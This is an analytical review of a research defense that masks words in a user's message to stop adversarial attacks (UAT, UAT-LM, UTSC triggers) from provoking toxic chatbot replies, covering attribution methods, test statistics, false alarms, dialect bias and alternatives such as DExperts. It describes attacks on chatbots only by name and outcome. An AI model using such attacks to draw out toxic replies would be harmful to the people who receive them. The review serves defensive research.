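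The removal test favors LERG over gradients and attention because LERG computes its scores by removing words, which is also how the test evaluates them. This would weaken the comparison for most purposes, but it makes the test more relevant here because the defense also removes words, at least if masking means deletion.

The user study matters less for the defense because it measures whether the chosen words make sense to people. Researchers distinguish this from faithfulness, which is whether the scores reflect what the model actually used. An explanation can look convincing and still be unfaithful. A comma or an odd spelling that no person would think important might trigger a toxic reply, and the defense would then need to find that token.

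Another limitation is that Tuan and colleagues tested LERG on human replies from mostly polite conversations, while the defense uses it on toxic replies from the chatbot itself. The chatbot's own errors aren't a problem here, because they are what the defender wants to trace. But the tests don't measure how accurate LERG is on insults, which may depend on the message differently than ordinary answers do.

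The removal test also averages over all the words of the reply, while the defense uses only the scores for the L1 token and often acts on the single highest one. A method can therefore do well on this test and still rank the wrong word first for "idiot". Tuan and colleagues warn against relying fully on the explanations. In one of their examples, LERG connected "carry" in the reply with "bags", "suitcases" and "luggage" in the message but failed to identify the phrase about carry-on luggage as a unit.

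### Attention as a shortcut

DialoGPT already computes an attention weight for each earlier token, so a defender could pick the words with the largest weights without the hundreds of extra runs that LERG needs. But researchers have disputed since 2019 whether such weights explain a model's output.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention weights with gradient scores and leave-one-out scores in models that classify text or answer questions. They measured agreement by rank correlation, where 1 means two methods rank the words in the same order and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. The correlation between attention and gradients averaged about 0.4 on sentences from film reviews and only about 0.1 on newsgroup posts.

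Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and left the rest of the model alone. In one negative film review, the model had put most of its attention on "waste". When they moved the attention to "was", the prediction stayed the same. They concluded that it's misleading to present the words with the most attention as the reason for an output.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but rejected the second argument. A model learns its attention weights together with its other parts, so replacing the weights by hand produces a model that nobody trained. They also argued that attention can provide a valid explanation even if others exist.

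To test whether attention weights carry useful information, Wiegreffe and Pinter passed them to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. On film reviews, this network reached an F1 score of 0.905 with weights from a trained model, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to make the same predictions with different attention. So the trained weights did contain information about which words matter. On some of Jain and Wallace's tasks, though, attention made almost no difference. Giving every word equal attention only lowered the F1 score for sorting news articles from 0.964 to 0.960. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that such tasks can't settle the dispute.

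*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes that most of this debate concerned small recurrent classifiers with a single attention mechanism. The small DialoGPT in Mehrabi and colleagues' experiments has 144 attention heads across 12 layers, so a defender would have to choose a way to combine their weights.

For masking, the removal test is more informative than the dispute over what counts as an explanation. Deleting the 10% of tokens with the most attention hurt the chatbot's predictions less than deleting 10% at random, and in the user study, words picked by attention did about as well as words picked at random. A better way of combining the attention heads might help, but based on these results, a defender has no reason to use attention instead of LERG.

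### Scores from incomplete messages

LERG's scores depend on how DialoGPT handles fragments such as "My the again." People rarely write like this, and DialoGPT learned from whole messages. If the probability of "idiot" drops when "burned" and "toast" are removed, the cause may be the loss of those particular words or the message no longer making sense. Sundararajan and colleagues raise the same concern about tests on images, where a classifier's score may fall only because the altered picture is unlike anything in its training data.

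The problem also affects most current assistants, which, like DialoGPT, predict text from left to right. It makes faithfulness harder to test, because the usual test deletes the highest-scoring words and measures the effect. A method could do well on this test by finding words whose removal disrupts the model's output, even if those words didn't lead to the reply.

Some of that confusion is acceptable for this defense. If masking means deletion, the chatbot will have to answer an incomplete message, so it is useful to know how it reacts to one. But the defense usually deletes a single word, while LERG_S averages over messages missing anywhere from one word to all of them. The messages missing the most words are the least natural, and they still count toward the score.

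Long prompts are also hard to score because an assistant's input can run to thousands of tokens, and every altered version requires another run of a large model. Newer methods for summarization and question answering need fewer runs because they score larger parts of the text, but masking a whole sentence would remove much more of what the user wrote. Asking the model which words led to its reply takes even less computation, but the answer can be less faithful than scores based on removing text. Gradient scores, which some defenses for later assistants use, need fewer runs than LERG but require access to the model's weights.

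## How much toxicity did the defense remove in tests?

In the main test, the defense removed every reply that Toxic-bert classified as toxic. This is weak evidence of how well the defense works, because it also used Toxic-bert to check each draft and kept producing drafts until one passed. Other classifiers measured smaller reductions. The smallest was 23%, in a much larger test on GPT-2.

### The main test

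Mehrabi and colleagues had one copy of the chatbot DialoGPT-small attack another in 100 conversations of ten turns each. Each conversation started from a sentence that set the topic. Fifty came from Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations on mostly neutral subjects, and fifty from Reddit, where the subjects were more sensitive. The attacker opened with an ordinary message and attacked on the third turn.

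For each attack, the researchers counted toxic replies with the defense off and on, in the same 100 conversations:

defense effectiveness = (toxic replies without the defense − toxic replies with it) / toxic replies without the defense

If an attack draws 12 toxic replies and the defense removes all but 3, the defense is 75% effective. The calculation excludes conversations in which the attack fails even without the defense, so the number of toxic replies matters more than the number of conversations.

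Mehrabi and colleagues show attack success in bar charts, with separate bars for the Wikipedia and Reddit halves but no printed values. The axis labels stop at 12% for Toxic-bert, 16% for Perspective API and 40% for the Safety classifier. If the bars show the success rate within each half, Toxic-bert flagged at most about 13 of the 100 replies to any of these attacks. The attacks worked at least as well in the Wikipedia half, so neutral topics gave no protection.

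### Why 100% was almost guaranteed

The test counted toxic replies with the same classifier and threshold that the loop uses to reject drafts. The defense would therefore score 100% even with useless attribution scores, unless the loop ran out of words to mask or the operator stopped it early.

The non sequitur reply, which uses no attribution, also reached 100%. Mehrabi and colleagues repeated the test with 15 versions of the UTSC attacks, changing which classifiers the attacker used to choose its messages, and the defense scored 100% on all of them. But Toxic-bert was the gate each time, so these repetitions add little evidence.

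Hartmann and colleagues describe the same problem on a larger scale. Developers used Perspective API to filter training data, label examples and then grade the resulting models, so models that inherited its errors could still score well.

The number of masks is more informative than the 100% result, because the loop doesn't force it to be small. A defense that had to mask half of every message would also have reached 100%, but it would have left the chatbot little to answer. One mask was enough for every attack except UAT-LM, where it was enough in almost 90% of cases.

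### What other classifiers and people found

Perspective API and the Safety classifier are better measures of how much toxicity remained. The axis labels on the chart of their results for five attacks stop at 70%, so even the best of these ten results was well short of 100%. In four other versions of the chart, the attacker used fewer classifiers to choose its UTSC messages, and the labels stop at 60% in three of them.

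Some of the shortfall may come from replies that the defense never touched. If Toxic-bert was the gate throughout, a reply that passed Toxic-bert went out unchanged, even if Perspective API would have flagged it. This limits what the defense can achieve by any other measure:

largest possible reduction = replies flagged by both the gate and the other classifier / all replies flagged by the other classifier

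For example, suppose the Safety classifier flags 40 replies and Toxic-bert flags 12 of those 40. Even if the defense fixes all 12, the reduction measured by the Safety classifier will be only 30%. A low figure from another classifier can mean that the masks failed or that Toxic-bert rarely triggered the defense. Mehrabi and colleagues don't report how many replies both classifiers flagged, which would separate the two explanations.

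A similar limit probably applies when people judge toxicity. Crowdworkers found about 20% of the replies toxic after the UAT, UAT-LM and UTSC-1 attacks, while Toxic-bert flagged at most about 13%. At least about 35% of the replies that people found toxic would then have passed the gate, so the defense could have removed at most about 65% of the toxicity that people saw. This estimate is rough because it combines a rounded percentage with the scale of a chart.

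Crowdworkers also rated the toxicity of replies from the defended chatbot, in a study that mainly compared the relevance and fluency of different defenses. Three people rated each of 27 conversations per defense, for a total of 81 ratings per defense. Human ratings would be the most useful evidence here, but these add very little because the chart of toxicity ratings has no printed values and the text gives no percentage. The text reports only how well the raters agreed on toxicity, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.56 for the two-layer defense, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

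The three classifiers are also less independent than they appear. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the software family that includes Toxic-bert was trained on data from three competitions run by Jigsaw, the part of Google that built Perspective API. The Safety classifier and Toxic-bert were both trained partly on Wikipedia comments. Hartmann and colleagues also cite evidence that Perspective API systematically misses hateful remarks that require background knowledge to recognize. If Toxic-bert has the same weakness, a redraft can replace an open insult with a veiled one, and both Toxic-bert and Perspective API will rate the reply as less toxic.

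There are also errors in the opposite direction, since some of the replies that the defense removed as toxic were probably not toxic in the ordinary sense. In one example, the attacker writes "racist cat" and the chatbot answers "I hate cats". In another, GPT-2 continues a sentence about criticism of the military by mentioning allegations of sexual slavery, much as a news report might. The paper presents both as toxic replies that the defense replaced, although neither is rude to a person or group.

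### A much larger test on GPT-2

Mehrabi and colleagues also tested the defense on GPT-2, which continues whatever text it is given. They used about 100,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset for measuring how often language models produce toxic text. Its creators selected sentences from web pages, in equal numbers from four bands of Perspective API scores, and split each into a prompt and a continuation (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023, *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*). The prompts were not designed to attack GPT-2. The defense looked for L2 tokens in the prompt instead of in a user's message.

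The researchers ran only one round of masking and then counted the toxic continuations again:

| Classifier | Reduction in toxic continuations |
| --- | --- |
| Toxic-bert | 81% |
| Perspective API | 31% |
| Safety classifier | 23% |

This is the most useful result in the paper. The chart's axis goes to 8,000 toxic continuations, so the counts are far larger than in the DialoGPT test and chance affects the percentages much less. The defense also ran for only one round, so the loop couldn't push the Toxic-bert figure to 100%. After that round, Toxic-bert still flagged 19% of the cases it had flagged before.

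The gap between 81% and 31% has several possible causes. Toxic-bert is the least sensitive of the three classifiers, so many continuations that Perspective API flagged may never have triggered the defense. The new continuations may also have scored just below Toxic-bert's threshold but still above Perspective API's. Or masking may have removed the words that Toxic-bert reacts to but left the continuation offensive. To tell these causes apart, one could take only the continuations that Toxic-bert flagged and report what share of their replacements the other two classifiers rate as non-toxic. A high share would mean that masking works but the step that detects toxic continuations needs to be more sensitive.

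Operators who measure toxicity with the Perspective API can expect one round of the defense to reduce it by closer to a third than four fifths on material like this.

### Attacks that people wrote

In the main test, DialoGPT generated the UTSC attacks against itself, so the messages were in the chatbot's own style. To check whether the defense also works against human-written attacks, Mehrabi and colleagues attacked DialoGPT themselves. They provoked a toxic reply in 10% of cases, and one round of the defense reduced toxic replies by 70%.

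The defense did worse against attacks by people than against automatic attacks, where one mask usually removed all the toxicity Toxic-bert detected, possibly because people spread the provocation over several words or refer to something earlier in the conversation. But the paper doesn't report how many attacks the researchers tried, or which classifier or person judged the replies. If they tried 100, they got about 10 toxic replies and fixed 7. A standard 95% confidence interval for 7 out of 10 runs from about 35% to 93%, so the defense could usually fail or nearly always work.

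The researchers also knew how the defense worked, but they don't describe trying to get around it.

### Masking the attacker's own trigger

A defender normally doesn't know which tokens an attacker used as the trigger, but researchers running an experiment do. As a comparison, Mehrabi and colleagues tested trigger masking, which masks the known trigger and has the chatbot answer again. For UAT and UAT-LM, whose triggers have six tokens, they tried masking all six and masking only one.

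| Attack and tokens masked | Reduction from masking the known trigger | Reduction from one mask chosen by attribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UTSC-1, trigger word | 75% | 100% |
| UTSC-2, trigger word | 50% | 100% |
| UTSC-3, trigger word | 0% | 100% |
| UAT, all six trigger tokens | 71% | 100% |
| UAT, one trigger token | 71% | 100% |
| UAT-LM, all six trigger tokens | 77% | almost 90% |
| UAT-LM, one trigger token | 55% | almost 90% |

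All of these figures come from Toxic-bert. A defender who knows the trigger does worse than one who has to guess, possibly because the chatbot reacts more strongly to another part of the message. In a UTSC attack, the trigger word only starts the message, and DialoGPT writes the rest. If the trigger is "liar" and the full message is "liar, your whole family is disgusting", masking "liar" leaves the insult to the family in place. LERG scores every word in the message, so it can choose "disgusting" instead. Mehrabi and colleagues give the same explanation, that words generated after the trigger are sometimes more toxic than the trigger itself.

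The UAT result is harder to explain. Masking the one token chosen by attribution eliminated every toxic reply, while masking the entire six-token trigger eliminated only 71%. If the decisive token had always been part of the trigger, masking all six tokens would have removed it too. Perhaps it was sometimes elsewhere in the message. Perhaps masking six tokens left DialoGPT so little text to respond to that its reply was toxic for a different reason, or the second draft was toxic by chance. The paper doesn't examine these possibilities.

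Trigger masking also gets a second draft, so if lucky second drafts explained most of attribution's success, trigger masking should have benefited just as much. But it left between 23% and 100% of the toxic replies in place. This suggests that which word is masked probably matters, although Mehrabi and colleagues don't report second drafts from the unmasked message for comparison.

Attribution did best in all seven rows, which is encouraging, but several rows share the same toxic replies and the counts behind them look very small. For UAT-LM, "almost 90%", 77% and 55% would all fit an attack with nine toxic replies, if the last two figures were truncated rather than rounded. Eight out of nine is 88.9%, seven is 77.8% and five is 55.6%. The 0% for UTSC-3 could come from one or two replies. Perspective API gave the replies to that attack an average score of 0.11 with a variance of 0.01, so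 a reply at the 0.5 cutoff would have been almost four standard deviations above the average.

### How much can 100 conversations show?

Suppose an attack succeeds in 20 of the 100 conversations, which is about the rate that human raters found, and a defense fixes all 20. Its true failure rate could still be well above zero. If the defense fails with probability f each time, independently, the chance of 20 successes in a row is (1 − f)²⁰. The usual upper bound is the failure rate at which such a perfect record would happen only 5% of the time:

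(1 − f)²⁰ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

So a perfect record on 20 toxic replies is compatible with a defense that fails on one toxic reply in seven. With fewer toxic replies, the bound rises quickly:

| Toxic replies, all fixed | Upper bound on the failure rate (one-sided, 95%) |
| --- | --- |
| 7 | 35% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |

This calculation is not relevant to the full loop when Toxic-bert is both the gate and the measure, because that design already rules out most failures. It does apply to the finding that one mask was enough, and it would apply to a perfect score from an independent judge.

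On GPT-2, one round of masking failed in 19% of the cases that Toxic-bert had flagged. If the failure rate were the same on DialoGPT, masking would still succeed on all nine of nine toxic replies about 15% of the time. The apparent difference between the two models could therefore be partly due to chance, at least for any single attack.

The attacks all used the same 100 conversations, so a topic that made DialoGPT easy or hard to fix could affect several results at once. Combining the results would give a larger sample but wouldn't remove this problem. Mehrabi and colleagues also ran the analysis only once. Repeating it a few times with different random choices in decoding would have shown how much the percentages vary, and testing new opening sentences would have been more useful still.

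### Repeating the tests

The paper appeared at NAACL, a major conference on language processing, in July 2022. As of October 2026, no independent replication of the two-layer defense seems to have been published. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) replicates a related method, DExperts, which uses two additional models to steer a language model's word choices. Its results therefore can't confirm or refute the figures for masking.

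Anyone can still download the models and the researchers' code to repeat the Toxic-bert measurements. The Perspective API figures are harder to reproduce because Google has retrained the classifier since 2020, often without telling its users. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023, they found 11,676 toxic prompts, compared with 21,744 in the published dataset, using the same cutoff of 0.5. For UDDIA, a method of reducing toxicity, the worst-case toxicity score of the same text fell from a published 33.2% to 23.6% within months.

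The 31% reduction on GPT-2 was a fair comparison when Mehrabi and colleagues made it, if they scored the text from before and after the defense with the same version of the scoring tool. A later version would probably flag fewer continuations in both sets, which could raise or lower the percentage. Comparing the 31% with a figure for another defense from a different year is also risky. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers rescore all the text whenever they compare methods, and publish the generated text with the date of scoring.

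Researchers have little time left to do this with Perspective API. The service is still running, but according to its closure notice, Google accepted requests for access or higher usage limits only until February 2026. Researchers who already have access can use it until it closes. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* reports a free rate of one request per second. At that rate, scoring 100,000 continuations would take about 28 hours, and scoring them before and after the defense would take up to 56 hours.

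## What does the defense cost the conversation?

The two-layer defense can make a conversation worse in two ways. When the chatbot has written something toxic, the replacement may be less relevant or less fluent than a good reply would have been. When the gate flags a harmless reply by mistake, the defense masks part of an ordinary message. Mehrabi and colleagues measured the first problem in a small human study but not the second, which probably affects more replies if most users are well-meaning.

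### How people rated the replacement replies

The quality ratings come from the same study as the toxicity ratings. The study included 27 conversations for each of three defenses (the two-layer defense, the non sequitur reply and trigger masking) and 243 ratings in total. Mehrabi and colleagues hired the raters on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and accepted only workers with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 85%. The workers scored the relevance and fluency of the defended reply and the coherence of the whole conversation from 1 (poor) to 3 (good).

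The two-layer defense scored highest on relevance and fluency. Most of its relevance ratings were moderate or good, while the non sequitur reply did poorly. Mehrabi and colleagues write that the non sequitur reply led to less coherent conversations than their defense did, but they don't claim that their defense scored highest on coherence, so trigger masking may have matched or beaten it on that measure. The paper shows the averages only as lines on a chart.

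The workers agreed moderately well. Fleiss' kappa was about 0.5 for relevance and between 0.42 and 0.45 for fluency. Since three ratings of the same conversation partly repeat each other, 81 ratings at this level of agreement carry about as much information as 40 independent ones. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 0.7, the averages of two defenses must differ by about 0.3 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation:

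1.96 × 0.7 × √(1/40 + 1/40) ≈ 0.31

The gap in relevance between the two-layer defense and the non sequitur reply is probably larger than that, and one would expect a gap because the non sequitur changes the subject on purpose. The fluency result is odder, because people wrote the non sequitur template and it is grammatical, so it's hard to see how the small DialoGPT could write more fluently. Perhaps the workers marked the template down for interrupting the conversation, in which case the fluency score partly measures relevance.

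The workers also didn't rate the replies DialoGPT writes when nobody attacks it, so we can't tell how much the defense lowers the quality of a conversation. We only know from the ratings that it does so less than changing the subject.

It's also unclear how Mehrabi and colleagues chose the 27 conversations. Toxic-bert flagged at most about 13 of the 100 replies to any one attack, so 27 conversations in which the defense acted would have to come from several attacks. If the defense never acted in some of them, the ratings for those conversations measure plain DialoGPT.

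### Why most edits may hit harmless replies

Apart from the delay, the defense can damage an ordinary conversation only through false alarms, because it doesn't change unflagged replies. How often this happens depends on the gate's false-alarm rate, the share of harmless replies it flags. Researchers more often report precision, the share of flags that are correct, and recall, the share of toxic texts the classifier catches.

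Si and colleagues checked all three classifiers against human labels. Three of the researchers labeled 950 sentences as toxic or not, and the majority label counted. The last column of the table is estimated from the other two, as explained below.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | Implied false-alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perspective API | 0.53 | 0.64 | about 6% |
| Safety classifier | 0.78 | 0.27 | about 1% |
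| Toxic-bert | 0.43 | 0.65 | about 10% |

(The paper's running text gives the Safety classifier's recall as 0.21, but 0.27 fits its published F1 score better.)

More than half of Toxic-bert's flags were wrong. It also caught more than twice as many toxic sentences as the Safety classifier, although Mehrabi and colleagues had ranked Toxic-bert as the least sensitive of the three. The two teams used different text and may have used different settings, so a ranking from one test may not hold in another.

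Si and colleagues don't say how many of the 950 sentences were toxic, but their figures for agreement fit a share of roughly one in ten. With that share, the false-alarm rate follows from precision and recall:

false-alarm rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × toxic share / (1 − toxic share)

For Toxic-bert, this is 0.65 × 0.57/0.43 × 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.10.

These figures don't carry over to everyday traffic. The sentences were posts from 4chan and Reddit, messages that an attack program wrote to provoke chatbots, and the chatbots' replies to both. Even the harmless ones were often borderline. For instance, Perspective API flagged "no, it doesn't. it just makes you look silly", but the human raters didn't. A classifier should make fewer such mistakes on small talk about cooking.

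But precision also depends on how common toxicity is, and this works against the defense. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) tested classifiers on 500 remarks from conversations in which people had goaded a chatbot. Perspective API had a precision of 82%. The published percentages imply that 217 of the remarks were unsafe, and that Perspective API flagged 75 of those and 16 of the 283 safe ones, a false-alarm rate of 5.7%. If only 0.5% of the remarks had been unsafe and the classifier had made errors at the same rates, its precision would have been 3%.

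Suppose a chatbot writes 10,000 replies, of which 0.5% are toxic. The gate catches 65% of toxic replies, as Toxic-bert did for Si and colleagues, and flags 1% of harmless ones. Then:

- The chatbot writes 50 toxic replies. The gate flags about 32 of them and misses the rest.
- It writes 9,950 harmless replies, and the gate flags about 100.
- The defense therefore acts on about 132 replies, and three quarters of them were harmless.

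The next table repeats the calculation with different assumptions but the same recall. Each cell gives the share of the defense's edits that affect harmless replies.

| Share of replies that are toxic | 0.1% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 2.5% false alarms | 10% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 23% | 75% | 88% | 97% |
| 5% | 3% | 23% | 42% | 75% |
| 20% | 1% | 6% | 13% | 38% |

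The bottom row is close to the conditions of the attack tests, where people judged about 20% of the replies toxic. Under those conditions, a gate with a 1% false-alarm rate wastes few of its edits on harmless replies. If the same chatbot's users were friendly, the gate would mostly edit harmless replies.

If false alarms are independent and occur in 1% of harmless replies, a user who receives 20 harmless replies has an 18% chance that the defense has rewritten at least one of them. *Anticipating Safety Issues* draws on psychology research to argue that people hold algorithms to higher standards than they hold other people, and that users may not tolerate even a small increase in false alarms unless the system seems much more useful. With masking, users won't see that anything was blocked, only a reply that seems to have missed part of what they wrote.

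### How often do classifiers flag harmless replies?

The 1% in the example is an assumption. Nobody seems to have published a false-alarm rate for Toxic-bert on chatbot replies in ordinary conversation. Some other figures are useful substitutes, because the share of all replies that a classifier flags in polite conversation is roughly the upper limit of its false-alarm rate.

*Anticipating Safety Issues* reports such a test, using 180 excerpts from conversations between crowdworkers who had been told to be pleasant. Perspective API flagged 3 of DialoGPT's 180 replies (1.7%) and the Safety classifier flagged 15 (8.3%), but only two replies were flagged by both. When DialoGPT answered 180 tweets, the rates rose to 2.2% and 12.2%. Si and colleagues also tested DialoGPT on polite crowdworker chat but got a different result. They sent the messages one at a time, without the earlier conversation,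 and neither classifier flagged any reply to a non-toxic message.

Some of the flagged replies are harmless. The Safety classifier flagged BlenderBot for writing that it was "more of a whiskey guy" than a wine drinker. The classifier was trained on data labeled for what isn't acceptable to say to a stranger in a friendly online conversation, which covers more than toxicity, so the mention of alcohol may have been enough. Both classifiers flagged a reply in which DialoGPT wrote that it was "pretty sure he's dead" during a chat about cooking fish. The reply is strange and unpleasant, but it doesn't insult anyone.

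The Perspective figures are the better guide to Toxic-bert, since the two classifiers agreed on 96% of the sentences that Si and colleagues checked. A false-alarm rate around 1% is therefore plausible for polite conversation, but it's far from certain, because 3 flags in 180 replies are compatible with a true flag rate from about 0.3% to 5%.

Newer classifiers don't clearly do better on this measure. *PGuard* (2026) tests guard models, which check an AI assistant's input and output for many kinds of harm. On real, harmless text traffic, versions of its own model flagged 2.32% to 2.80% of replies on average, roughly as many as the other guard models tested. When the traffic included images, the rates were 0.07% to 0.18%. If the rate in the worked example were 2.5%, 88% of the edits would be to harmless replies.

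The rate of false alarms depends as much on the threshold as on the model. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) evaluates detectors that look for risk building up over a whole conversation. The researchers set each detector's threshold to catch 90% of the attacks in a benchmark, then tested it on about 1,000 harmless conversations that people had shared online. One detector flagged 11.6% of them, and 20.0% when its threshold was set on a paraphrased version of the benchmark. Two others flagged none. These rates are per conversation, so they aren't comparable with rates per reply, but an operator who tunes a gate only on attacks could also get more false alarms than expected.

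Large language models can be much more precise than older classifiers. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), a person checked 200 discussions among programmers that a language model had labeled toxic and found 7 mistakes, a precision of 96.5%. A specialized detector in the same project tended to flag isolated frustration regardless of the surrounding discussion. These were human discussions, not chatbot replies, but the results suggest that a gate that reads the whole conversation might avoid many needless edits, though it would require running a larger model on every draft.

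### False alarms about identity and dialect

False alarms are more common in some conversations than in others. Words for minority groups often appear in abuse in the examples used to train classifiers, so some classifiers learn to treat the words themselves as a sign of toxicity.

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) describes this problem in text generated by language models, which is closer to a chatbot's replies than social media posts are. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of a standard model's continuations but in 4.1% of those that Perspective API flagged. For a model trained on data filtered to remove toxic text, the share of flagged continuations containing the word was 30.2%. As a rough check, one of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% unclear and 34% toxic. The jump to 30.2% looks like the base-rate effect again, since mistakes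 about identity words can make up more of what the classifier flags as a model writes fewer real insults.

As a result, the two-layer defense can remove a user's identity from their message. In an invented example, a user writes "I told my parents I'm gay" and the chatbot drafts "It takes courage to tell your parents you're gay." If the gate flags the draft because of "gay", that word is the L1 token. LERG will probably trace it to the same word in the user's message, and the defense will mask it. The chatbot then has to answer "I told my parents I'm ____". A non sequitur reply would at least be an obvious refusal to discuss the subject, whereas masking makes the chatbot carry on as if the user hadn't mentioned being gay.

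In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran Toxic-bert, the defense's gate, on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English. The African American English tweets had an average toxicity score of 0.28, compared with 0.15 for the others, and Toxic-bert flagged more of them at every threshold except the extremes. Average scores for "identity hate" differed by a factor of almost nine, though both were below 0.05.

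But this doesn't give a false-alarm rate, because Ghimire assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, and some may not have been. An automatic model had also sorted the tweets by dialect, and the two groups covered different subjects. Part of the difference could come from subject matter or swearing.

*Not Safe for All* (2026) avoids most of this difficulty by rewriting the same text in several dialects, although the filters it tests check prompts for image generators. One filter wrongly flagged 15.58% of harmless prompts in standard American English and 32.37% in African American English. Its rate barely changed for Indian English and fell for Jamaican English. Another filter missed more toxic prompts when they were in dialect. So we can't assume that a bias found in one classifier exists in another. Still, the general pattern for African American English is well established. *Harm Is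 Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews earlier work on tweets, including a 2019 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English.

*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) notes that dialect bias in toxicity detection suppresses Black authors' speech on social media more often than that of others. The gate in the two-layer defense checks only the chatbot's replies, so a user's dialect can't trigger it directly. The dialect could still trigger it indirectly if the chatbot picks up the user's way of writing, which is plausible for a model that tends to copy from its input. Users who write in African American English would then have more of their words masked. Nobody appears to have tested this.

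### What masking can delete

The damage from a false alarm depends on which word the defense masks, which is often the word the chatbot was responding to. Losing the L1 token may be worth it when it is a real insult, but when it is harmless, the defense may remove the main thing the user wanted to say.

Suppose a user writes "My dog died this morning" and the chatbot drafts "Damn, that's awful." The gate flags the swearing, and LERG traces "damn" to "died". If masking means deletion, the chatbot then receives "My dog this morning" and might answer "Aww, what breed is he?" This reply passes the gate. A rater checking for toxicity would pass it too, and would probably call it fluent and relevant because it's about the dog. But it is much worse for the user than the original reply, because it ignores the dog's death.

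If the defense masks "not" in "I'm not angry with Sam", the chatbot may offer advice on calming down. If it masks "Sam", the chatbot can't tell whom the user means. Function words like "not" are less likely to get the highest score than words like "angry", but the algorithm can still mask them.

An operator could reduce the harm by letting the chatbot redraft once from the complete message before masking anything. If one swearword in the first draft triggered the gate, the second draft may well pass, and it will be based on everything the user wrote. This wouldn't help much with "I told my parents I'm gay", because a sensible second draft would probably also use the word "gay". Mehrabi and colleagues' algorithm masks words without trying a second draft first.

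### Computing time

Masking also takes time, most of it in LERG. For each sample, LERG_S runs the chatbot twice, once with the token that it is scoring and once without it. The total is

2 × tokens in the message × samples per token.

The chatbot can score all the words of a fixed reply in one run, so longer replies don't need more runs. Tuan and colleagues don't say whether they drew their 1,000 samples for each token or in total. A 20-token message would take 40,000 runs in the first case and about 2,000 in the second.

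Neither paper reports how long this took. Tuan and colleagues used a single graphics card, as Mehrabi and colleagues did for their DialoGPT tests. If a card could do 500 runs per second, 40,000 runs would take 80 seconds and 2,000 would take 4 seconds. Four seconds might seem like a slow reply, but few people would wait more than a minute in a casual chat. A second round of masking would nearly double the time.

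The average number of runs per reply is lower because the defense acts on few replies. In the worked example, it acts on 132 of 10,000. At 40,000 runs for each of those, LERG would average about 530 runs per reply sent, while writing a 20-token reply takes 20. Three quarters of LERG's runs would be for replies that had nothing wrong with them. At 2,000 runs per flagged reply, the average falls to about 26, roughly the same as writing the reply.

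LERG can be run with fewer model runs. For messages of up to 14 tokens, trying every subset takes fewer runs than drawing 1,000 samples per token. The burned toast message, with seven tokens, needs 128 runs instead of 14,000. For longer messages, LERG_L fits the scores of all tokens to the same set of altered messages, so 1,000 samples take about 1,000 runs whatever the length. The scores are likely to be somewhat worse, since LERG_L did less well than LERG_S in Tuan and colleagues' tests.

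The gate itself adds a smaller delay to every turn. One run of Toxic-bert is quick, but the chatbot has to finish its draft before the gate can score it, so the user can't watch the reply appear word by word. Few users would notice this with DialoGPT's one-line replies, but with an assistant that writes several paragraphs, they would have to wait for the whole text, even on the great majority of turns, when the gate finds nothing.

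## What are the alternatives to masking words?

An operator can also get safer replies without changing the user's message. Some methods steer the chatbot's choice of words while it writes, and others train it in advance to answer provocative messages differently. Both leave words like "died" or "gay" in the message the chatbot reads. But each method needs its own kind of access or training data, and some make the chatbot safer mainly through canned replies.

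### Steering the choice of words

Before a language model picks a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. A steering method changes the logits, or the internal numbers that produce them, so that toxic words become less likely.

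An early example is PPLM (Plug and Play Language Model), from 2020. At each token, it uses the gradients of a toxicity classifier to push the model's internal state toward less toxic text. This takes several rounds of computation per token, so PPLM is slow. GeDi, from the same year, uses a second language model to estimate how likely a text is as toxic writing and as non-toxic writing. It then compares the two estimates with Bayes' rule to get a toxicity probability for every possible next token at once.

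Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, replaced the classifier with two extra language models. They trained the "expert" on non-toxic comments and the "anti-expert" on toxic ones. At each step, all three models compute logits for the next token, and the method combines them:

adjusted logits = z + α × (z⁺ − z⁻)

Here z comes from the model that is writing, z⁺ from the expert and z⁻ from the anti-expert, while α sets the strength of the steering. Suppose the model is choosing between an insult and a neutral word, with α = 1 and these made-up logits:

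| Next word | Model | Expert | Anti-expert | Adjusted logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insult | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 + (0.5 − 3.5) = 0.0 |
| Neutral word | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 + (2.5 − 1.5) = 3.5 |

Before steering, the insult has a probability of e^3.0 / (e^3.0 + e^2.5) ≈ 0.62. After steering, its probability is e^0 / (e^0 + e^3.5) ≈ 0.03. With α = 2, the value Liu and colleagues used, it would fall to about 0.0006.

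An anti-expert trained on toxic comments also gives high logits to ordinary words like "the", so subtracting its logits alone would damage the grammar. Adding the expert's logits prevents this because the expert also gives "the" a high logit, and the two nearly cancel.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Large with 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They generated 25 continuations per prompt and used Perspective API to check whether at least one was toxic. Because PPLM was slow, they ran it on only 1,000 of the prompts.

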